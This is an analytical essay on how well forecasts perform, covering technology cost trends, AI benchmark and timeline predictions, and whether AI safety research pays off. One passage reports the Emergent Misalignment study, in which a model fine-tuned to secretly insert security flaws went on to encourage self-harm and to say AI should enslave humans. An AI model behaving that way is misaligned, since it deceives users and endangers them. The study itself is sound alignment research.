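The hindcasts cover only technologies that turned out to improve. The researchers selected them using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year in their data. A funder choosing between new programmes does not know which will improve, so its errors could be larger than the formula implies.

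Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted, but most of the six energy technologies beat their forecasts for 2019. Past errors can indicate how wide an interval should be, though these results do not support shifting every forecast in the same direction.

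The energy comparisons all end around 2019, after a decade in which many governments supported clean technologies and that support worked better than almost anyone expected. In another period, the same experts might have been too optimistic.

An expert can judge the research correctly and still get the cost forecast wrong. Many experts in the energy surveys assumed a particular research budget, while actual costs also depended on subsidies, mass production and competition. If additional factories made solar power cheaper than an expert predicted, the error is weak evidence about whether the expert was right about the payoff of laboratory research.

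For a new field, the main obstacle is the lack of a long record, and models based on production have the same problem. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that a forecast also depends on what the modeller assumes about how knowledge spreads, such as whether a European manufacturer benefits from a Chinese one's experience. Different but defensible assumptions led to substantially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate. A range that allows only for uncertainty about the learning rate would therefore be too narrow.

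### Asking experts about the design instead of the cost

Experts can still help when a technology has no cost record, but researchers may do better to ask them about its characteristics than about its future price. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, use a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate characteristics such as how complex the technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised for its site. The researchers then project the technology's costs from the learning rates of older technologies with similar characteristics, meaning the percentages by which their costs fell with each doubling of capacity.

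Complex or heavily customised technologies, such as nuclear power plants, have usually had low learning rates. Solar panels are simple and standardised, and one study that Mueller and colleagues cite puts their learning rate at 34 percent. An expert who has worked on a design can probably judge its complexity better than its price in 2035. Experts' judgments of complexity determine which past technologies the forecast draws on, and the spread of learning rates among those technologies helps set the width of the forecast interval.

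Mueller and colleagues report that the method's projections overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. That is encouraging, but very wide ranges would also overlap with most outcomes. The method also requires a forecast of how often capacity will double, which depends on the same policies and markets that solar and wind experts misjudged.

Geothermal power shows how much the choice of method can matter. In 2024, the International Energy Agency used expert elicitation to project that costs could fall by up to 80 percent by 2035. Mueller and colleagues instead collected data on all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years, 206 of which had cost data. They estimated a global learning rate of −20 percent (90 percent confidence interval: −41 to −3 percent), meaning that costs rose by 20 percent with each doubling of capacity.

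Interviews with 51 experts suggested that this was because developers used the best sites first, rock and regulations differ from place to place, and drilling crews have practical knowledge that is hard to pass on. Learning rates also varied by country, from 18 percent in the United States to −53 percent in New Zealand.

Even at the solar learning rate of 34 percent, an 80 percent fall in cost would take nearly four doublings of capacity. At the American geothermal rate, it would take eight doublings, to more than 250 times today's capacity. Much of the hope for lower costs rests on newer designs, which depend less on finding natural hot water. They start from a small base, so their capacity could double quickly, and the old plants may be a poor guide to their costs. Mueller and colleagues also used the ratings to assess these designs, and concluded that they may have higher learning rates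 than the old ones in suitable places but are unlikely to match the rapid global cost declines of other renewables.

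## Judging forecasts of AI progress and timelines

Wind power experts could learn within five years how far off their forecasts were, but nobody can yet do the same for a forecast of when AI will match human abilities, because it hasn't happened. A funder still needs a rough date. If the audit programme takes three years and the models that most need auditing arrive in two, the results will come too late, however well the experts judged the technique. The usual substitute is to check how accurately the same people forecast AI questions that have already been resolved.

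### Why short questions have to stand in

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's weaknesses. They work at the research organisation RAND and had language models draft most of the text. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

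The problem will remain after AGI arrives, because its arrival is a single event and gives all forecasters the same one outcome. People may also disagree about whether it has happened. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

The order in which timelines are proven wrong is also misleading. Anyone who said that AGI would arrive by 2025 is already wrong, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2080 is too late until AGI arrives. Until then, the only timelines proven wrong will be those that were too early, even if the late ones are further from the truth.

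Short questions avoid these problems. There are dozens of them, and most have clear answers. They can show whether an expert is calibrated and whether the expert knows the field well enough to beat a simple extrapolation.

Short-range records are much weaker evidence about long horizons. The economists who were too sure of growth two years ahead were not sure enough a few months ahead, so forecasters can have a good short-range record and still be poorly calibrated at long range. Muehlhauser looked for better evidence and found little. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made "superforecasters" famous for their accuracy, looked one to six months ahead. An earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock included forecasts for 25 years ahead, but even among the ten-year forecasts, only a few had come due when he published in 2005. In that study, accuracy declined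 toward chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from others' descriptions.

Short-term questions about AI also tend to cover different subjects from long-term ones. Most concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A forecaster can predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge how soon a system with those scores could do someone's job.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

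In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest that was an early test of AI forecasts. Professional forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. It scored about 50 percent, roughly what they had expected for 2025.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 asked a wider range of questions. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 outcomes concerned AI: scores on MATH, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold-medal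 performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These probabilities allow a rough check of the intervals if each one is the chance the group gave to a result at least as good as the real one. An outcome then falls inside an 80 percent interval if its probability is above 10 percent, and inside a 90 percent interval if it is above 5 percent. On that reading, the experts' 80 percent intervals contained all three benchmark scores and just missed the olympiad result. The superforecasters' 80 percent intervals contained only the QuALITY score, though their 90 percent intervals would have contained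 all three benchmark scores. So both groups underestimated progress every time, but only the superforecasters' intervals were much too narrow.

The more closely the four results are linked, the less surprising they are together. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in language models caused all four. If those advances alone determined all four results, the combined probability would be that of the least likely result, 2.3 percent. For the experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 8.6 percent.

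The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.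 The median probably beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

### What the LEAP panel expected

LEAP, the monthly panel of AI experts, began in mid-2025, and some of its forecasts can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compares several of them with later events. The table combines his figures with figures from Murphy and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

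| Question | Central forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-style mathematics) | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
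| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The research group METR measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. Its figure covers tasks suited to automatic testing, mostly in software, so a figure of three hours does not mean AI can do any three-hour job.

All five outcomes were above the central forecast, but that alone doesn't show the intervals were too narrow. For the share of work, the panel's pooled standard deviation was more than three times the size of the miss, so the outcome was well within the range experts thought possible. The FrontierMath forecasts are harder to defend, because only 23 percent of experts gave a median of 90 percent or more for 2030, and the score passed that level about four years before that date.

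Todd also reports his own record of five forecasts. He counts three as inside his intervals and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as far too low. He regards this as a record of underestimating AI, but it is also consistent with good calibration. LEAP asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, so if those are his intervals, only half of the outcomes should fall inside. A calibrated forecaster with two misses would also have both on the same side half the time. But five forecasts are too few to establish much, and some of the ones he counts as hits were for the end of 2026, which was still two months away when he counted them.

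### Problems with the yardstick

Some of these misses reflect measurement error as much as forecasting error. LEAP gave its panelists a starting value of 2 percent for the share of work hours spent using generative AI, so those who forecast 4 percent for the end of 2025 were predicting that the share would double. The starting estimate was later revised to a range whose midpoint for November 2024 was 4.1 percent. If the 5.7 percent figure comes from a comparable series, the share grew by about 40 percent from that midpoint. These panelists overestimated the growth but still underestimated the level, because their starting value was too low.

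LiveCodeBench Pro has a different weakness. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that its hard set had only 15 problems, so each additional solved problem adds almost 7 points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33 percent, compared with 7 percent for each of the four earlier models and 20 percent for the four combined.

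Luck matters with so few problems. A model that solves 20 percent of such problems in the long run would get at least five out of 15 about 16 percent of the time. Since the LEAP question counts the best score that any model achieves, one lucky result can determine the answer. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53 percent, or eight out of 15 if the set was the same size, and the same model would do that well less than 1 percent of the time.

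*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) documents similar problems across the field. The project began as an attempt to forecast milestones in AI capabilities but became an audit of the evidence. New versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale, testers changed their procedures, and many of the repeated observations came from a few sources. Anyone who scores a forecast should therefore specify the test version and procedure in advance.

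Even then, people may dispute the result. LEAP asked when AI systems would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) recounts that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched superforecasters.

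Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects this in *Not So Fast*. It considers the comparison, which uses human scores from 2024, fundamentally flawed, and notes that professional forecasters still lead AI by a large margin in the quarterly contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Tetlock Among the Machines* is by a writer who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so both sides have a stake in the question. Matching superforecasters is also different from beating them. If AI does beat them by 2028, the superforecasters will have been right and the public five years too pessimistic.

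### Do experts always underestimate AI?

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, leaving safety measures behind. The benchmark results support this claim, and progress in mathematical research probably does too. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

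Public predictions have often failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four of them as wrong:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- It would write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- It would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

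The one success was the olympiad gold medal, to which superforecasters had given 2.3 percent.

The score of one in five does not show that AI forecasts are usually too optimistic. The site's owners collect the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold, and predictions with early dates are the first to fail. The predictions also came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were miscalibrated. Todd judges AI company leaders less harshly, and thinks a listener who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

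*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the group AI Futures published in 2025, also forecast events too early. Todd reports that progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, so something the group placed 20 months after publication would take between 22 and 29. The error is small, and possibly not an error at all. The scenario shows the course the group thought was most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so they should have expected events to run somewhat late. Even this group underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

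Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. Experts have underestimated test scores and company revenue, while some company leaders have been too early in predicting when AI would do people's jobs. Experts therefore don't always underestimate AI progress, and a funder who moved every AI forecast earlier would make some correct ones wrong.

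Even the long run of underestimates is weaker evidence than it seems. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so the forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. If progress had slowed instead, the same forecasts might all have been too high.

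One correctable mistake is to extrapolate low scores on a difficult benchmark by adding points instead of multiplying. Going from 2 to 4 percent can take about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent in one period and adds 2 points per period will predict 8 percent after two more periods and 10 percent after three. Doubling the score each period gives 16 and 32 percent. Doubling fails near the top of the scale because scores can't exceed 100 percent.

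### How much the wording matters

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"), and when every occupation will be fully automatable. The high-level machine intelligence dates for 2022 to 2024 and the 2024 occupation date come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. The other two occupation dates come from Sarma and colleagues.

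| Survey | Median year for every task | Median year for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close together. The survey paper does not establish why they are so far apart, but it suggests that the different definitions and phrasing may contribute.

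Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. A survey can ask for the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent, or for the chance by a given year, and someone with a settled belief would give consistent answers to both. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A funder that uses only one wording will get an interval that omits this uncertainty. The effect of wording is not always this large. When the 2024 survey asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, the average answer was 18.3 percent for the general version and 18.2 percent for three versions combined.

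A probability is also easy to misread. LEAP offered its panel three descriptions of AI progress by 2030. The average expert gave a 23 percent chance that the panel will, in 2030, consider the "rapid" description the closest match, not that everything in it will come true.

### When the dates move

In 2016, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected machines to do every task by 2061, 45 years later. In 2024, the median forecast was 18 years away. Different people answered each time, so the difference doesn't measure how much individuals changed their forecasts. Only 10 percent of those invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

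The median moved earlier in all three repeat surveys. If researchers could predict that it would move earlier again in the next survey, they should already have given an earlier date. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people react too slowly to the evidence, although three revisions could easily go in the same direction by chance.

An expert's timeline can move later, but not earlier, just because time has passed without AGI, so a later date doesn't necessarily mean the previous forecast was wrong. For example, an expert who sees a 4 percent chance of AGI each year will always have a median about 17 years away. That expert would give a median of 2041 in 2024 and 2043 in 2026 without having changed any belief about AI.

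### A wide timeline

The 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey disagreed a lot. LEAP's experts also disagree a lot, and their disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

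One person's timeline can also be very wide. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The middle half of this forecast spans 18 years, and a quarter of the probability lies after 2045.

We can judge whether the blogger's 18-year span is wide by comparing it with the forecast of someone who has no special knowledge. Researchers have pursued human-level AI for about 70 years. Suppose a forecaster knows only this, and assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point between the start of the search and its success. The chance of waiting more than t further years is then 70 / (70 + t), which gives a median of 70 years and a middle half from 23 to 210 years. By giving a much narrower span, the blogger claims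 to know a great deal.

The reasons he gives for his interval matter more than its width. AGI could come early if AI speeds up AI research, and late if progress stalls or if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows it more than he expects. Researchers can observe each of these, so a funder can ask how the forecast would change if one of them happened. He includes dates after 2045 because he could be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and because some sensible people expect slow progress. That part of the interval reflects general caution, so no particular event would narrow it.

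A funder can judge whether an expert's wide timeline reflects the right amount of caution by checking whether the expert gives equally wide intervals for short-term questions, and how often those intervals contain the outcome. The funder should be suspicious of a wide timeline if the expert can't name anything that would shift it.

### Whether near-term accuracy predicts long-range views

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The organisers had hoped that the most accurate forecasters would share a view of the long-run risks, which would have given everyone else a reason to adopt it.

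With 169 people, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a strong relationship between the scores and the estimates is unlikely. But luck affects the scores, which weakens the measured correlation. If luck caused three-quarters of the differences in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and estimated risk would be measured as only 0.2. The scores cover bioweapons, energy and nuclear arms as well as AI.

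On the four AI outcomes alone, the experts gave higher probabilities to what happened than the superforecasters did. They were also more inclined to expect great changes later, giving a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, compared with 1 percent from superforecasters. Their better record on the four outcomes is some reason to take their longer-range views more seriously, but it comes from comparing just two groups over one period of rapid progress. More XPT questions come due in 2030, and the results will show whether accuracy over five to eight years is more informative.

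Until then, a funder can check whether an expert's short-range and long-range forecasts are consistent. Hadshar did this for the XPT with a model from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI. The model estimates how much computing power it would take to build transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15 percent in a year. It then uses growth in spending and improvements in algorithms to project when developers could afford that much computing power.

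| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest AI training run, 5th to 95th percentile | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2070, from the model with the group's inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2070, as the group stated it | 3.75% | 16% |

The participants' stated chances are far below those the model produces from their own forecasts of spending and algorithms. They may have good reasons to reject the model. Some might think that enough computing power would produce very capable AI, but that regulation and slow adoption would keep the economy from growing so fast. Or they may never have compared their stated chances with their other forecasts.

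The spending forecasts also conflict with Epoch's 80 percent interval, which runs from 34 to 91 percent a year. The ranges do not overlap, so a funder knows before any outcome arrives that at least one will miss the true growth rate. The conflict is partly a matter of definition, because Epoch extrapolated recent growth, while the XPT figures are averages for 2024 to 2050, and no company could increase its spending by half every year for that long. But the gap is still very large. Over 26 years, the superforecasters' range implies that spending grows by a factor of 5 to 15, while the bottom of Epoch's range would imply a factor of about 2,000.

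## Judging forecasts of what AI safety research will achieve

Some forecasts about AI safety research can never be checked, whereas AI timelines can be checked once AGI arrives. Nobody can observe how much the research reduces risk, which is what the funder is ultimately paying for, so forecasters can't build a track record on it as they can on grant milestones and experimental results.

### Grant milestones

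When Open Philanthropy's staff recommended a grant, they could add predictions, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee would reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed 2,850 of these predictions across all of the funder's causes, from farm animal welfare to AI. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 of those as true or false. The last column of the table is calculated from Prieto's counts.

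| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Calibration was good except in the bottom row, where only five of eight predictions came true. If each of the eight had a 95 percent chance and they were independent, five or fewer would come true about 0.6 percent of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, though it is weaker because this row was the worst of ten. Prieto advises staff to state a lower probability when they feel almost certain.

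The top row is relevant to intervals because setting a p10 also requires judging how likely an unlikely outcome is. The predictions in that row had an average stated probability of 6 percent and came true 11 percent of the time. Intervals from the same people might therefore be somewhat too narrow, but with 44 predictions the gap could easily be due to chance.

Staff were much weaker at discrimination. Prieto measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. The score has three parts:

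Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of all predictions that came true, 51 percent, so the last term is 0.250. Resolution measures discrimination by how far the percentages in the table's last column spread out around 51 percent. It would be 0.25 if staff had separated the successes from the failures perfectly. It was 0.037, which leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration, so almost all of the staff's error came from not knowing which predictions would come true.

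The table also shows that if we pick one prediction that came true and one that didn't, the first had the higher stated probability about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas discrimination takes research into each question. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

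The record may make the staff look more accurate than they were, because the person who made a prediction usually also scored it and could interpret an ambiguous result in their own favor. Staff also had some control over the outcomes of some predictions, such as an 80 percent chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. They had not yet scored 487 of the predictions that were due, often because the grant was still active, and had set aside another 115, some of them too vague to judge. Unlike in the economists' surveys, Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and how far ahead staff were predicting, but suspects that staff avoided the hardest long-range questions.

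### Predicting what experiments will find

A programme's payoff depends partly on whether its ideas work, and experts sometimes fail to foresee even large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way have encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans.

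Before publishing, the team asked other people to predict the result. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the people in this "little survey" did not expect it. A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, describes those surveyed as experts and treats their surprise as a sign of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding of alignment.

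The survey is weak evidence about calibration because the team already knew that its result was surprising, and researchers have little reason to poll their colleagues about a result everyone expected. Even a well-calibrated expert who gives twenty findings a 5 percent chance each should expect one of them to happen. To learn whether experts are surprised too often, someone would have to ask them about every experiment in a programme before it runs.

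In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in five areas of language-model research, one of them alignment. Five researchers judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of the 45, or 49 percent.

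Those researchers may still have some skill. With 45 pairs, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy of 60 percent. Wen and colleagues also chose difficult pairs, and each judgment took only nine minutes on average. But the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. Individuals sided with the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for five people tossing coins.

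The outcomes were partly predictable. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 29 of the 45, and on 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585. Its accuracy was 64 percent on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen before. Without that training, the same model did no better than guessing. Human experts rarely get to study the outcomes of thousands of comparable projects. The model's lead over the human experts on the 45 pairs is only about one and a half standard errors, but its results on the larger set show that the written descriptions contain useful clues.

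### How predictable experiments are

Language models can easily make hundreds of predictions, so testing them gives a better idea of how well anyone can predict an experiment. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models how much each of 269 ideas would change the score on an ordinary machine-learning task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82 percent of the ideas. Its predictions shared about half of their variation with the results (R² = 0.49).

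The researchers conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations of the results on that task, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. The slope of its predictions plotted against results was 0.61.

A funder sees the prediction first, so it needs the slope of results against predictions. This is R² divided by the slope of predictions against results, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 unit, the actual improvement averaged only about 0.8 units. For the other four models, the average was between 0.62 and 0.72 units. These predictions were too large, so a funder who raised them because of the reported underestimation would make them less accurate.

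Both statements are true because the largest results are partly unpredictable. Many of the ideas that turned out best did better than anyone could have foreseen, so even an ideal forecaster would seem to have underestimated them. A funder could be misled in the same way if it looks back at its most successful grants, finds that experts had predicted smaller gains, and concludes that the experts were too pessimistic. Bansal and colleagues also cite research in which language models overestimated effects in social science experiments. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, depending on how that research compared predictions with results.

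Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. If skill transfers this poorly between two ordinary machine-learning tasks, an expert's record on, say, model evaluations may be a poor guide to their forecasts about interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers.

Even a perfect forecaster would have some error, because results vary by chance. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. From the spread of results, they estimate that someone who knew the true average score for every experiment would still have an average error of 0.21 on the paper's scale. A forecaster who assumed that each score would equal the previous one had an error of 0.61, so chance accounts for at least a third of that forecaster's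 error. The best models' error is about halfway between these two figures. For the audit programme, the funder could have two teams audit the same models independently. If their detection rates differ by 10 points, an expert who gives an interval 4 points wide is claiming more precision than the measurement allows.

Forecasters also do better with records of similar experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which draws on more than 2,600 experiments, such records raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. Supplying them could help more than switching models or letting a model reason for longer. A funder could likewise give its experts the results of earlier programmes before asking for an uncertainty interval.

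### Forecasting one's own success

Much of what a funder hears about a proposal comes from the people who want to carry it out. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, studied a similar case, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success. They had the model list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving. It gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them.

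The researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7 percent, and it solved nine, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50 percent every time.

The probabilities were still useful for ranking. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems it gave less than a 70 percent chance of solving, and 3 of the 8 it gave between 80 and 89 percent. A solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. The figure for Open Philanthropy's staff is the same, so the model and the staff discriminated about equally well, though on very different questions. They differed in calibration, which is easier to repair afterwards than discrimination.

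But nine successes are too few to be sure of the ranking. The standard error of the 71 percent is roughly 10 points, even before accounting for links between successes. One argument solved two of the problems and another solved three, so the nine successes represent at most six separate ideas.

The model's overconfidence probably comes partly from how it chose its problems. Someone who picks the most promising problems from a long list tends to pick ones whose chances they have overestimated. The same selection effect applies to grant applications, because researchers propose the projects they think will work. An applicant could be well calibrated about research in general and still be too optimistic about the proposals they submit.

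Other people had already solved six of the original 100 problems. If the model had solved them again, it would have met its target without achieving anything new. Funders face the same risk with milestones, since a programme can reach one without producing any payoff.

### Valuing nine AI safety grants

None of these records covers reductions in the risk of catastrophe. One experiment shows how hard it is for experts even to estimate such a payoff consistently. Six researchers who knew the field estimated the relative value of all nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. They judged how much good each grant had done compared with what would have happened without it.

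All but one of the researchers used two methods. In the first, they compared grants in pairs, saying for instance that one was worth 1 to 10 times as much as another, and software converted the answers into a value for each grant. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

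Each method gave a 90 percent interval for each grant, and in many cases the same person's two intervals did not overlap. When that happens, at least one of them must be wrong, as with the conflicting forecasts of AI spending. Checking for overlap can therefore test intervals even for payoffs that nobody can observe. A calibrated 90 percent interval misses one time in ten, so two of them should fail to overlap at most one time in five. Someone whose intervals fail to overlap more often than that cannot be calibrated under both methods.

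The researchers then saw their two sets of answers side by side, gave a best guess and discussed the grants for an hour. Afterwards they estimated the values again, on a scale where all nine grants added up to about 100. The new intervals mostly overlapped. For the grant to GovAI, a group at Oxford studying the politics of AI, the narrowest interval was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. All six intervals included the range from 48 to 54.

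Intervals as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 overlap easily. The researchers may also have converged because they shared information, deferred to whoever knew a grant best, or felt social pressure. The organiser considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy and suggested checking it against a separate group, which would at least show whether the answers depended on who took part.

The organiser also thought the ranges were generally too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. One possible reason is that some researchers gave a range for a grant's actual value, while others gave a range for its expected value, which is an average over all possible outcomes.

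A commenter raised a related objection to asking for distributions. These grants are valuable because they change the probability of a catastrophe, so a distribution over their value is a distribution over a probability, and people may disagree about which uncertainties to include. Suppose an expert thinks a research direction has an 80 percent chance of being useless and a 20 percent chance of being worth 50 units. The expert could report an expected value of 10 with no uncertainty, or a p10 and p50 of 0 and a p90 of 50, so the same belief could produce an interval with no width or one 50 units wide.

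The organiser replied that distributions reveal disagreements that single numbers hide, and that funders need distributions to work out what further information is worth. Both sides have a point, and the funder can satisfy both by saying which quantity it wants. The commenter proposed asking people, before a grant is made, to forecast the estimate they will give afterwards. The funder can score these forecasts against a clear answer, but the scores would show how well experts predict their own later opinions, not whether those opinions are right.

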